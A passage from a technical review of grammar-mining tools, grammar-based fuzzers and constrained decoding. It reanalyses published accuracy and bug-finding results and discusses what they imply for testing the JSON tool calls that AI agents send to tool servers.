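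XVada is clearly ahead of TreeVada on the larger languages, though Liquid raises its average considerably, from 0.38 without it. XVada's advantage comes from recall, which averages 0.43 against TreeVada's 0.07. Its precision is slightly lower, at 0.63 against 0.68. A fuzzer using XVada's C grammar would cover more of the language than one using TreeVada's, but about three-quarters of the programs it generated would be invalid.

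NatGI (Arefin et al.) reports an F1 of just 0.07 for the JSON grammars that a language model wrote without parser feedback.

### The effect of seeds and test sets

Arefin and colleagues also ran XVada with only a few randomly chosen seeds, five for each small language and ten for each larger one. F1 on JSON fell from 0.94 to 0.75. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.58 on the small languages and from 0.47 to 0.32 on the larger ones. F1 on Tiny-C, a small subset of C, fell from 0.89 to 0.17, but F1 on C rose from 0.24 with 60 seeds to 0.43 with ten. XVada's pruning step, which removes optional parts from the seeds, raised F1 on JSON from 0.64 to 0.75 but raised the average for small languages by only 0.03. They made only one random selection per language, so individual results may be partly due to chance.

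For most of these languages, the seeds came from the reference grammar, which a tester facing an unknown format does not have. Generated seeds also differ from real programs. For the Crucio paper, Li and colleagues took C, C++, Java, Lua and Rust programs averaging about 2,000 characters from a public code collection, and TreeVada ran out of memory on all five languages. In the XVada comparison, the seeds for the same languages averaged between 95 and 249 characters, and TreeVada finished every time. XVada's scores on these languages therefore apply to short, synthetic programs. The Liquid seeds came from a real test suite, but so did the Liquid test programs, which may help explain the very high score.

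Duplicate test strings can also distort recall. In 2022, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller published a replication study of GLADE that challenged the original results and supplied new test languages, each with 1,000 test programs. Arefin and colleagues found duplicates in 17 of the 18 languages they examined. In the worst case, a language of integers, 515 of the 1,000 test programs are the single character `0`, so a grammar that accepts only `0` would have a recall of 51.5%. For Lua, 322 test programs consist of a single whitespace character, and for MySQL, 287 are empty. For the XVada comparison, Arefin and colleagues kept four of the reference grammars and generated new seeds and tests without duplicates.

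The same group had used the older test sets for NatGI. On those sets, TreeVada averaged 0.32 across Lua, C and MySQL. Its recall on MySQL was also 0.32, but most of that could come from accepting the empty program. The XVada paper used new tests, different seeds and a different sampling depth, and TreeVada's average on the same three languages was 0.09. NatGI averaged 0.57 under the old conditions and XVada averaged 0.27 under the new ones, so these figures don't show which of the two is better.

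### The dispute over Crucio

Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 1.00 for Crucio on JSON and an average of 0.70 on C, C++, Java, Lua and Rust. When Arefin and colleagues exported Crucio's grammars and tested them the same way as the others, the JSON grammar scored 0.03. The best score was 0.47, on a toy language called While, and the four larger languages that Crucio finished all scored 0.00. Arefin and colleagues attribute the gap to two choices in the original evaluation.

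Li and colleagues measured precision and recall on different versions of each grammar Crucio learned. For recall, they used the automata that Crucio learns for names and other tokens, so a grammar learned from the single name `FooBar` could accept many other names. For precision, they used only the tokens in the seeds, so the same grammar generated `FooBar` every time. The first version is less likely to reject a valid name, and the second is less likely to generate an invalid one. The reported F1 combines these advantages, although neither version has both.

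The other choice is a new measure, swap precision. Li and colleagues took test programs that the mined grammar could parse, rather than generating whole programs from it, and swapped pieces that had the same name in the grammar. They then counted how many of the resulting programs were valid. Each swap leaves the rest of a valid program unchanged, so it can expose only one mistake at a time, whereas a program generated from scratch can fail at any step. If each step has a 5% chance of error, a single swap succeeds 95% of the time, but a program that takes 20 independent steps is valid only 36% of the time.

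Arefin and colleagues found both kinds of precision in the logs published with Crucio:

| Language | Swap precision | Sampled precision | F1 with swap precision | F1 with sampled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| C++ | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Lua | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Rust | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The Crucio paper predates this criticism, but in it Li and colleagues do argue for swap precision. They say that sampling favours grammars that generate short strings, and that anyone can manipulate it. To show this, they built deliberately bad grammars in which most rules reproduce a few real examples and a handful of others accept almost anything. On JSON, their bad grammar had perfect sampled precision and perfect recall, but a swap precision of only 0.035. Bettscheider's digit grammar shows the same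 weakness in sampling.

Which precision is more useful depends on the fuzzer. Many grammar-based fuzzers generate whole inputs from the start symbol, as Arefin and colleagues note, and sampled precision predicts how many of those inputs will be valid. Swap precision is closer to what a fuzzer achieves by altering recorded inputs. Using two grammars is harder to defend, but the re-test is also flawed, because the exported grammars contain only the tokens in the seeds. A valid test program with a new variable name therefore counts against recall, however well Crucio has learned the structure around it. The While language has no free choice of names, which would explain why Crucio did best there. The re-test probably understates Crucio's accuracy, and a fairer one would use the automata for both measures.

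### Testing deeper combinations

In work with Andreas Zeller, published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, Bettscheider replaced random sampling with a systematic search based on k-path coverage, a measure described in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage* (2022). At depth 1, the test strings must cover every symbol of the grammar. At depth 2, they must cover every symbol beneath each of its possible parents, and so on. In JSON, a number inside a list is a deeper combination than a number alone, and a number inside a list inside an object is deeper still. For each combination, Bettscheider's program generates a string that contains it and as little else as possible.

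He applied this to the grammars from five earlier studies, including those of Stalagmite, the tool that needs no seeds, and Mimid, which tracks how a parser's code processes each seed. The table shows Arvada's result on Tiny-C and some of the JSON results.

| Miner and language | Measure | Originally reported | Depth 1 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvada, Tiny-C | precision | 73% | 75% | 46% |
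| Arvada, JSON | precision | 95% | 99% | 84% |
| TreeVada, JSON | recall | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| Kedavra, JSON | recall | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Mimid, JSON | recall | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Stalagmite, JSON | recall | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Across all the grammars, precision at depth 5 was more than ten points below the published figure in 22% of cases, and recall was that far below in 30%. Some of the largest drops may be misleading. Kedavra's recall on Tiny-C fell from 100% to 1%, but Kedavra leaves whitespace out of that grammar and the test did not put it back, so Bettscheider warns that the true accuracy may be higher.

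The method also shows which constructions are missing, which a single recall figure of 90% does not. TreeVada's JSON grammar accepted other lists and accepted values elsewhere, but it rejected every list that contained just one value, such as `[null]`. A tester would notice this gap quickly with tool calls, where a list of one recipient or one file is ordinary.

### Miners that analyse the parser itself

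Access to a parser's code can make up for missing seeds. Stalagmite first derives a grammar from the code, then generates strings from that grammar and runs them through the parser. When the parser rejects a string, Stalagmite tries to narrow the rule responsible without excluding known valid strings. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* reports that this refinement raised F1 for three JSON parsers written in C: from 94% to 100% for harrydc-json, from 94% to 99.6% for cJSON and from 78% to 84% for Parson. Parson contains a loop that reads part of the input backwards, which Stalagmite's analysis cannot handle. Stalagmite took between 11 and 25 hours per parser.

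For comparison, Bettscheider gave Kedavra and Mimid seeds that KLEE, a separate program, found by exploring paths through the parser's code. Kedavra had an F1 of 62% on harrydc-json and 78% on cJSON, and produced no grammar for Parson within 24 hours. Mimid had an F1 of 58% on harrydc-json and could not process the other two. Both had precision above 96% but recall between 41% and 66%. In the XVada comparison, Kedavra reached 97% recall on JSON with seeds from a reference grammar, so much of Stalagmite's advantage here probably comes from not needing seeds.

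*GDBMiner*, by Eisele, Hägele and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that uses a debugger to record which part of a running program reads each input character. The paper compares it with Arvada and TreeVada in 50 runs per program, giving all the tools the same 20 random seeds in each run. On three JSON parsers, written in C, C++ and Rust, GDBMiner's average F1 was between 72% and 80%, only one to four points above Arvada's, and it took three to nine times as long. Its precision was much higher than Arvada's (96% to 100%, against 77% to 82%), but its recall was lower. On Tiny-C, GDBMiner's F1 was 5%, against 76% for TreeVada, because the Tiny-C program converts characters to tokens before parsing, so the debugger can no longer track the characters.

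These methods need a copy of the program that the tester can analyse or debug, so they can't be used on a tool server that can be reached only over a network. Their grammars can, however, expose parser mistakes that accuracy scores do not show. The harrydc-json parser accepts `{1: "foo"}`, although JSON allows only strings as field names. Stalagmite's grammar includes this mistake and still scores 100%, because accuracy is measured against what the parser accepts. Bettscheider did not find the mistake in the grammars from Kedavra or Mimid, most likely because no seed contained it.

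### What the JSON scores mean for tool calls

JSON is a published standard, and the reference grammar in the XVada comparison describes it with seven non-terminal symbols. A tester can copy a correct JSON grammar instead of mining one with an F1 of 0.94. What the tester doesn't know is what a tool requires beyond JSON. Even a perfect JSON grammar would describe the calendar tool `add_event` with a recall of 1 but a precision close to zero, because random JSON hardly ever contains a title and a priority from 1 to 5. A grammar that captured the calendar tool exactly would also do badly on the JSON benchmark.

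The JSON benchmark does not test whether a miner can learn a tool's field names, numeric limits or dependencies between fields. Numeric limits look particularly difficult. According to Arefin and colleagues, XVada generalizes numbers in fixed steps, from the digits it has seen to any digit and then to any positive whole number. It takes each step if the parser accepts ten sample inputs. If a tool accepted priorities from 1 to 5, ten random digits would almost certainly include an invalid one, so XVada would keep only the priorities in its seeds. If the tool accepted 0 to 8, all ten samples would pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the grammar would then wrongly allow 9. XVada would not learn the limit in either case unless its seeds contained every permitted value.

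These benchmarks barely test dependencies between parts of an input. XML's opening and closing tags must match, but the version that Eisele and colleagues took from the Arvada experiments allows only the letters a to d as tag names, so a miner can learn the rule as four separate cases. Listing cases would not work for a calendar tool that required an event's end time to be later than its start.

The benchmarks are more relevant to tools whose JSON arguments contain strings in another language, such as URLs or SQL queries. The curl results suggest that mined URL grammars are moderately accurate at best, with F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.79. XVada's MySQL grammar took 21 hours to mine and accepted 12% of the valid test queries.

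## Bug-finding experiments with grammar-based fuzzers

Even when the grammar is accurate, the way a fuzzer generates inputs from it affects which faults the fuzzer can reach.

### From rules to inputs

The simplest grammar fuzzers rewrite a string one symbol at a time, which is slow. Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) describe a faster design in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* that turns each rule into a function. The function picks one of the rule's alternatives at random, writes out its fixed text and calls the matching function for each symbol. Such fuzzers can generate millions of inputs per second, far more than a tool server with a rate limit would accept.

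Recursive rules need a limit. Here is one for a search filter:

```
<filter> ::= <test> | <filter> and <filter> | <filter> or <filter>
```

If the fuzzer picks each alternative equally often, it replaces one filter with two in two-thirds of cases. The probability q that the expansion ever ends satisfies q = 1/3 + (2/3)q². The smaller solution is 1/2, so half of all attempts would go on forever. Fuzzers therefore cap the depth and choose alternatives that finish quickly near the cap. In Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2024), *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers*, the cap for the open-source generator Grammarinator is 60 levels for JSON, web addresses and XML, but only 20 for the more complex programming language Lua. Without a cap, the generator or the parser could run out of time on huge inputs. However, a capped fuzzer never tests deeper nesting, where a parser may run out of memory.

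A fuzzer can also modify inputs it already has. It stores each input as a tree that records which grammar rule produced each part. It can replace a branch with a newly generated one of the same type, or swap branches of the same type between two inputs. In `[3, [1]]`, for example, the inner list is a value, so the fuzzer can replace it with another value to get `[3, 5]`. Swapping `[1]` with the inner list of `[[2, 2], 0]` gives `[3, [2, 2]]` and `[[1], 0]`. All of these results follow the grammar, whereas deleting random characters would often leave a bracket unmatched.

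### Choosing what to keep

A black-box generator does not track what its inputs do inside the program. A coverage-guided fuzzer adds code to the program to record which parts each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and modifies it to create more inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing with Grammars* contrasts the two approaches. It also reports that LangFuzz, a grammar-based fuzzer that builds new JavaScript programs from fragments of existing ones, has found more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters.

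Coverage guidance needs a copy of the program, as do grammar miners that analyse a parser's code, so it does not work on a tool server that the tester can reach only over a network.

### Mined grammars in use

Bastani and colleagues used GLADE's mined grammars for fuzzing as early as 2016. Valid inputs from these grammars reached up to six times as many new lines of code as valid inputs from two other fuzzers, one of them the widely used afl-fuzz. The comparison counted only valid inputs, which puts afl-fuzz at a disadvantage because it changes raw bytes and so breaks most structured inputs. The experiment measured code coverage, so it does not show that GLADE would find more bugs.

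Arefin and colleagues ran the most direct test of a mined grammar on Python Liquid, a Liquid template engine with more than a million downloads a month. They had no reference grammar for it. The grammar XVada learned from 50 templates in a test suite from Shopify, the e-commerce company behind Liquid, was its most accurate for any of the larger languages.

The most serious flaw appeared before fuzzing began, while XVada was still learning the grammar. One of its test templates sent the parser into an infinite loop. The template contained a malformed `case` tag, which introduces a choice between alternatives, and no closing tag. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55865* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the parser hung because the marker for the end of the template lacked the right values in two fields. Anyone allowed to submit templates could use this flaw to tie up a service.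 Version 2.2.1 fixes it.

That record rates the flaw 7.1 (high), but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3035* (2026), the Python advisory for the same flaw, rates it 5.3 (medium). Both scores are for an attacker with limited privileges who can reach the service over a network. They differ only because the first record rates the loss of availability as high and the second rates it as low. In practice, the loss would depend on whether the service stops templates that run too long.

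It makes sense that a miner would find such a flaw, because XVada's swaps and deletions send the parser many near-valid inputs. But the set-up has to treat a hang as a failure. The Arvada experiments counted a time-out as acceptance, so they would have recorded this template as valid.

Arefin and colleagues then gave the mined grammar to Nautilus, a fuzzer that modifies grammar trees and uses coverage to decide which to keep. The original Nautilus is no longer maintained, so they ran it through LibAFL, a software library for building fuzzers. Nautilus found five more bugs, all of which the Python Liquid developers fixed. The bugs were in the handling of malformed or missing tag arguments, nested brackets and nested blocks of markup. These bugs made the program exhaust its resources or stop with an unhandled error.

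The mining was black-box but the fuzzing was not, so the experiment does not show what a tester could find without access to the program. Arefin and colleagues also did not compare the mined grammar with a handwritten one or with no grammar, so it is unclear how many of the five bugs Nautilus would have found without the mined grammar. All six flaws caused hangs, errors or resource exhaustion; a template that silently produced the wrong page would have gone unnoticed.

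An agent tool that accepts Liquid templates would pass them to an engine like this one, and wrapping them in JSON would not protect the engine.

### Inputs that are slightly wrong

A fuzzer that follows a correct grammar exactly never generates a malformed tag, so it misses parsers that accept input they should reject and many bugs in error-handling code.

Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2023), in *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers (Registered Report)*, proposed changing the grammar instead of the input. Their tool, Gmutator, makes small random changes to the rules, three by default, and passes the result to Grammarinator. It can let an element repeat or disappear, put two alternatives side by side, allow characters that the grammar excludes, or offer another rule as an alternative to the expected one. For example, it could change the rule for lists so that any number of closing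 brackets is allowed, including none:

```
original:  <list> ::= [] | [<items>]
mutated:   <list> ::= [] | [<items> "]"*
```

The mutated grammar G′ generates `[3` and `[3]]` as well as `[3]`. Each change only adds strings, so L(G) ⊆ L(G′), where L(G) is the set of strings that the original grammar G generates. This lets the fuzzer make one mistake deep inside an otherwise valid input.

In a preliminary test, Bendrissou and colleagues ran Gmutator three times, for an hour each, on two JSON parsers written in C, cJSON and Parson. It generated 82,465 inputs from 1,268 mutated grammars, but only 7,793 of them broke the original grammar. The others were still valid because the fuzzer had not used the changed part of a rule, or had used it in a way that the original allowed. Ordinary generation with Grammarinator produced 137,440 inputs in the same time and covered 24% of the branches (possible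 outcomes of decisions in the code) in cJSON and 19% in Parson. Gmutator's invalid inputs raised coverage by two percentage points for cJSON and three for Parson.

The invalid inputs also revealed three mistakes. cJSON accepted an invalid Unicode escape (a code that stands for a character). Parson accepted a list with a trailing comma, such as `[true, ]`, and it accepted two complete values in a row. Parson's developers acknowledged both problems but chose not to fix them, citing the principle that programs should be permissive about what they accept. That choice could matter in an MCP system, where the agent software and the tool server each parse part of the traffic, because one parser may accept a message that the other rejects.

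The full study, published in 2024, covered twelve programs that read JSON, Lua, XML or web addresses, with three 24-hour runs for each program and method. It also tested a simpler method that generates a valid input, then deletes or duplicates a random piece of it or inserts a keyword. Bendrissou and colleagues reported 17 issues to developers. By publication, the developers had fixed nine, confirmed another four, rejected two (both in Parson) and not yet responded to the other two. Three of the fixed issues were mistakes in the public grammars the researchers had started from. One of these grammars did not allow XML tag names to begin with an underscore.

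The simpler method did about as well as Gmutator, and manual checks found no issue that only one of them had identified. Parson accepted about 32,000 invalid inputs per run from the simpler method and about 7,600 from Gmutator, but most were duplicates, and each program generally had at most six distinct issues. Neither method found an invalid input that simdjson, the third JSON parser, accepted.

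Two of the findings depended on having a suitable test oracle. An old version of cJSON wrote past the end of its memory when an input had unbalanced quotation marks. The simpler method made it crash. Gmutator also triggered this error, but the program happened to keep running, so the researchers saw the error only when they repeated the test with a memory checker. Grammarinator's valid inputs did not trigger it.

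The other finding was a flaw in Wget, a program that downloads files from the web. When the user name in a web address contained a semicolon, Wget read part of it as the host name, so an attacker might be able to redirect a request to a malicious server. The internet standard allows such addresses, and the flaw came to light because Wget handled them differently from two other download programs, curl and Aria2, which accepted them. It later received a critical severity rating. The flaw could matter for an agent that fetches web pages, because a safety check that reads an address correctly does not help if the download program then contacts a different host.

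### Fuzzing a JSON-RPC server

Servers are harder to test than parsers because one request can affect the next. In *Grammar-Based Evolutionary Fuzzing for JSON-RPC APIs*, Veldkamp, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2023) tested Rippled, the server that runs the XRP cryptocurrency ledger. Rippled uses JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP also uses. It had no machine-readable specification, so they wrote one from the documentation, covering 34 operations and the types and limits of their parameters. Their program converted this specification into a grammar.

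One experiment compared three ways of using the grammar. The first generated new requests each time. The second also took earlier requests at random and added, removed or changed parameters. The third, evolutionary fuzzing, did the same but favoured requests that had produced unusual replies. The idea was that an unusual reply probably comes from code that earlier requests had not reached, so replies can be used to guide the fuzzer without access to the program.

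To compare two replies, the fuzzer adds up the differences between their values. Two different true-or-false values count as 1, numbers count by the gap between them, and strings count by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Values inside nested objects count for less, with a weight of 1/2 at the first level of nesting and 1/3 at the next. The fuzzer groups similar replies and scores each request by

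F = 1/(1 + s),

where s is the similarity between its reply and the closest earlier one. A reply unlike any other has an s near 0 and a score near 1.

Each method ran 10,000 tests, ten times over. The researchers measured coverage only afterwards, so it did not influence the fuzzing.

| Method | Median branches covered | p-value against the first method |
|---|---|---|
| New requests only | 7,502 | |
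| New and randomly changed requests | 7,573.5 | 0.557 |
| Evolutionary fuzzing | 7,742.5 | 0.006 |

Evolutionary fuzzing covered about 3% more branches than the first method, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Random changes on their own made no significant difference. The researchers tested only one server and reported no bugs, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage would expose more bugs. The scoring, as they describe it, also doesn't scale numbers, so two replies that differ only in a large account balance may look less alike than a success message and an error.

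The experiment suggests that a black-box fuzzer can learn something useful from a server's replies, and a tool server's published schemas would replace much of the specification that Veldkamp and colleagues had to write by hand. The time needed for testing may be harder to avoid. They reset the data and restarted the server before every test, and each test took about 13 seconds on average. Each test was a single request, so the fuzzer could not find faults that need a sequence of requests.

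### Bugs that coverage does not reveal

Even fuzzers that measure coverage have trouble finding bugs that depend on a sequence of calls. Google's security research team, Project Zero (2026), describes a bug in libxslt, a library that transforms XML documents, that requires passing the result of one function to another. A fuzzer may already have one input that calls the first function and another that calls the second. An input that calls both then adds no coverage, because the separate inputs have already run the same code. The fuzzer does not save the combined input, even though it is closer to triggering the bug.

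The fuzzer will probably find the right combination of two functions by chance, but longer chains quickly become harder to find. If there are 50 functions and any of them can feed any other, there are 2,500 possible chains of two and 125,000 of three. One remedy would be to record which results flow into which functions, but Project Zero knew of no practical fuzzer that did this.

Agents' tools could have the same problem. Suppose one tool searches for a record and returns its number, and another deletes the record with that number. Calling each tool separately may run all the code in both without deleting a record that the search found. Scoring replies by novelty might not help, because each reply might look familiar on its own.

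Project Zero's second criticism is that the saved inputs become too similar. When a small change reaches new code, the fuzzer saves the whole input and makes later changes to that copy, so large pieces of the same text spread through the collection. Generating inputs from scratch gives more variety, but late in a run a new input rarely reaches code that earlier inputs missed.

The suggested solution is to restart the fuzzer regularly. It begins with an empty collection and works alone for a set time. It then exchanges inputs with a server that stores the best finds from earlier rounds, continues for the same time with the combined collection, and starts again. Project Zero tried this on an old version of libxslt, running each set-up for a week on one machine. Two ordinary runs found five and two distinct crashes. Runs with restarts found more than either, and found them sooner. Working alone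 for an hour gave better results than ten minutes. Each of these settings was run only once, though, and the gap between the two ordinary runs shows how much results vary by chance. Distinct crashes can also come from the same bug.

### Adding constraints to a grammar

Some fuzzers enforce rules that connect different parts of an input by combining a grammar with constraints, which are conditions that the finished input must meet. Crump and colleagues give the example of a table stored as text. The grammar describes a row, and the constraint requires all rows to have the same number of fields.

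Finding inputs that meet the constraints is the difficult part. An early tool, ISLa, used a general-purpose logic solver that was very slow on text. Its successor, FANDANGO, generates a set of inputs, checks which constraints they break and modifies them until they pass. It was about a thousand times faster than ISLa on common grammars, but it tended to find trivial solutions. For the table, it produced only inputs with a single row or a single column. With three rows and three columns required, it took more than ten seconds to find one valid table.

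Crump and colleagues rewrote FANDANGO in Rust and changed how it searches. The new version, FANDANGO-RS, can treat each constraint as a separate goal instead of adding them all into one score. They tested it on a subset of C without conditional statements, arrays or pointers. The constraints required, for example, that programs declare variables before using them. For each setting, they spent about a minute generating programs and compiling them with gcc.

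| Goals | Programs generated | Valid programs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the grammar | 5,600 | 656 |
| Valid programs | 2,143 | 2,142 |
| Valid and complex programs, one combined score | 584 | 0 |
| Valid and complex programs, separate goals | 939 | 877 |

The constraints raised the share of valid programs from 12% to almost 100%, and separate goals were essential once the researchers also asked for complex programs. By one measure, the programs became less varied, as their coverage of the grammar's five-step combinations fell from 73% without constraints to 69% in the last setting. The researchers used the compiler only to check validity, so the experiment does not show whether such programs would find more bugs in it.

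For tool calls, constraints could require that the titles in a list be distinct, or that an end time be later than the start time. But someone has to know these rules and write them down, and none of the grammar miners described above learns them.

### Learning which combinations are likely

Real inputs often combine parts that the grammar does not require to appear together. In SQL, for example, a query that groups its results is more likely to filter the groups as well. An ordinary grammar fuzzer chooses each part independently, even if every rule has a fixed probability. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learns from examples how one choice affects the others. A tester can ask how likely a keyword is, or require that every generated input contain it. The tool works with placeholders for names and numbers, which a separate program fills in.

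The ExplainFuzz paper compares ExplainFuzz with Grammarinator on 15 artificial bugs in SQL and ten in XML, using four sets of seeds for each language. Each fuzzer generated 10,000 inputs at a time. On XML, ExplainFuzz triggered 82.5% of the bugs on average and Grammarinator 10%. The difference on SQL was small. The paper's summary gives 39.7% for ExplainFuzz and 35.3% for Grammarinator, but the results for the individual seed sets average 45.0% and 41.7%. The summary probably uses the wrong total, since dividing the same ExplainFuzz counts by 17 bugs instead of 15 gives 39.7%.

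Requiring particular keywords raised the share of bugs triggered to 63.3% on SQL and 100% on XML. The SQL result is about 18 percentage points above the corrected figure, though the paper reports an improvement of 24. The comparison also favors the method, because the higher figures combine results for several keywords, each with its own 10,000 inputs. On one XML seed set, the best single setting triggered 90% of the bugs, while the combined results reached 100%.

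The artificial bugs suit this method particularly well. A query triggers one of the SQL bugs if it contains certain keywords in a certain order and refers to a sensitive column, so requiring one of those keywords makes a trigger more likely. ExplainFuzz also fills its placeholders with real table and column names from the database, which Grammarinator does not have, and Baiget and colleagues acknowledge that these names contribute to the results. A fairer test would give both fuzzers the same names, since a tester who knows a tool's data could supply them to either.

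## Conformance tests: whether declared schemas are enforced

A tool's JSON Schema gives testers a set of constraints they would otherwise have to mine or write by hand, but it is useful only to the extent that models and servers follow it. A mined grammar could reveal where they deviate from the schema. Whether mining is worthwhile depends on how common these deviations are and whether simpler tests find them first.

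### Constrained decoding, token by token

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is writing. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the steps. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Before the program picks each token, a parser that has followed the output so far works out which tokens could come next. The decoder sets the score of every other token to −∞, which makes its probability zero. The program then picks one of the remaining tokens, the parser moves forward, and the cycle repeats.

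Suppose a model is writing a call to the calendar tool `add_event` and has just written `"priority": `. The schema accepts only the numbers 1 to 5, and the user wants top priority, which is 1. In this invented case, the model assigns 70% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin `"high"`, 12% to `5`, 6% to `1`, 2% to the other valid priorities combined, and 10% to invalid tokens such as `6`. The valid tokens total 20%, so when the decoder blocks everything else, the probability of `5` rises to 60% and that of `1` to 30%. The call will fit the schema but will most likely have the lowest priority. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written `"high"`, which an ordinary schema check would have caught.

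Tokens do not always correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. For example, a single token may contain two closing braces, which fits only if the outer object already has all its required fields. XGrammar, a widely used open-source decoder, therefore sorts the vocabulary in advance for each position in the grammar into tokens that always fit, tokens that never fit, and tokens that depend on context. It then has to check only the last group while the model generates text.

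An agent may have hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. XGrammar-2 lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a call to a particular tool. The decoder then applies that tool's schema until the arguments end. The decoder does not control whether the model calls a tool or which one it picks.

### Rules that decoders leave out

Model providers offer constrained decoding under various names, with guarantees of different strength. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while the newer Structured Outputs feature also ensures that the output follows the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that tool inputs match the schema, but only for a subset of JSON Schema.

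The unsupported part of JSON Schema includes some very common rules. AWS lists minimum and maximum values, string-length limits, and recursive schemas among the features its structured output does not support. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* also lists numerical and string-length limits as unsupported. With a decoder of this kind, the calendar tool would always receive a whole number as its priority, but the number could be 6. The developer could fix this by listing the five permitted values, which AWS does support, but a range from 17 to 4,203 would need a list of 4,187 entries.

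Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a function that moves unsupported constraints into field descriptions. There they serve as advice to the model, but the decoder does not enforce them. By contrast, according to *Supported JSON Schema Features* from the software company dottxt, a request fails if its schema contains an unsupported keyword, so the developer learns of the problem immediately.

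The riskiest case is a decoder that accepts a schema and silently drops part of it. *DConstrain* audits XGrammar for this problem. The audit began with 305 schemas from a public benchmark, all of which the DConstrain compiler had rejected. 178 of them use the keyword `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives, and 127 use `allOf`, which requires it to match all of them. XGrammar accepted 298 of the 305 and produced a grammar for each.

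The researchers then searched for complete JSON texts that fit XGrammar's grammar but broke the original schema. They found such a text for 124 schemas, 43 from the `oneOf` group and 81 from the `allOf` group. A standard validator confirmed all 124 violations, and a second validator confirmed 104. An older version of XGrammar accepted 123 of the same texts.

In one of these schemas, a value must match exactly one of integer, string, number, boolean and null. XGrammar accepts `0`, which matches two because it is both an integer and a number. The schema is probably a mistake, because taken literally it forbids every whole number. Another example is harder to excuse, because the schema requires an object and XGrammar accepts a bare `0`.

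The 124 schemas are 42% of the audited schemas that XGrammar accepted, but the audit covered only schemas chosen for their difficulty. Those 124 are 2.2% of the benchmark's 5,754 schemas. This share is a minimum, because the search was limited and nobody checked the other 5,449 schemas. The audit also tested only what the grammars permit, and a model might never write the offending texts.

### Fields in any order

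A decoder can also be stricter than the schema. JSON Schema lets the fields of an object appear in any order, but many decoders impose a particular order because a grammar that accepts every order grows too quickly with the number of required fields. *DConstrain* proves that for an object with k required fields, any finite automaton that accepts every order needs at least 2ᵏ states, and any context-free grammar that does so also grows exponentially with k. The same limit applies to mined grammars.

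An automaton that accepts required fields in any order needs a separate state for each set of fields already written, because each set needs different endings to complete the call. L*, the algorithm that sorts the beginnings of strings into states, uses similar reasoning. Ten required fields have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. A small grammar for a tool with many required fields must therefore exclude some valid orders or accept calls that omit a required field. DConstrain avoids the problem by keeping a list, outside the grammar, of the fields already written.

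The experiments in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) use diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Constraining these models is harder because tokens that are each valid on their own may be invalid together. In the paper's example of a two-character number, `1.` and `.1` are both valid, but a model that takes the first character from `.1` and the second from `1.` writes `..`, which is not a number.

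Imposing an order had a large effect on one of the two models. DiffusionGemma made correct tool calls in 37% of cases when it had to follow the schema's order and in 82% when it could choose the order. LLaDA2.2 made correct calls in 73% and 82% of cases, respectively. Every call was schema-valid in both settings. A tester who learned the format only from the calls of a decoder that imposes a fixed order would include that order in the grammar, even though the tool accepts any order.

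### Schemas that appear only in the prompt

Many systems put the schema in the prompt, let the model write freely and then check the result. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each question, a model had to name the people, places or things involved, gather facts about them, and answer, with a separate schema for each step. If a reply failed the check, the program sent the error message back to the model, up to three times.

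Of 3,997 attempts, 28% failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate was 9%. Retries usually worked, and 948 of 973 runs finished all three steps.

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Markdown fence around the JSON | 60.5% |
| Value breaks a length limit | 23.4% |
| Value does not match the required pattern | 11.2% |
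| Model returned the schema instead of data | 3.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

A Markdown fence is a line of three backticks that marks a block of code in a chat. A strict JSON parser rejects it, but many programs remove it first. Haiku produced 640 of the 681 cases. Most of the other failures were near-valid inputs of the kind a fuzzer generates on purpose. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the 250-character limit on one field, its text was 251 to 315 characters long. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, although identifiers had to start with a letter.

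Verma then removed the fences and checked the contents again, and only 48% passed. Nearly all the rest exceeded a length limit, but the model had received only an error message about invalid JSON, so it had no information about the limit. For Haiku, every step that used up its retries ended with a value that was too long. Grammar miners have the same problem, because a parser that stops at the first error rejects an input with one fault in the same way as an input with two.

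In the experiment, the program checked the format of certain identifiers in the final answer, but this rule was not in the prompt or the schema and appeared only in error messages. GPT-4o mini's one unfinished run failed on this check.

The failure rates depend on the limits Verma chose. When he checked Sonnet's 178 stored replies against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. The study also covers question answering, not tool calls. Some providers use a separate channel for tool calls, where fences would not occur.

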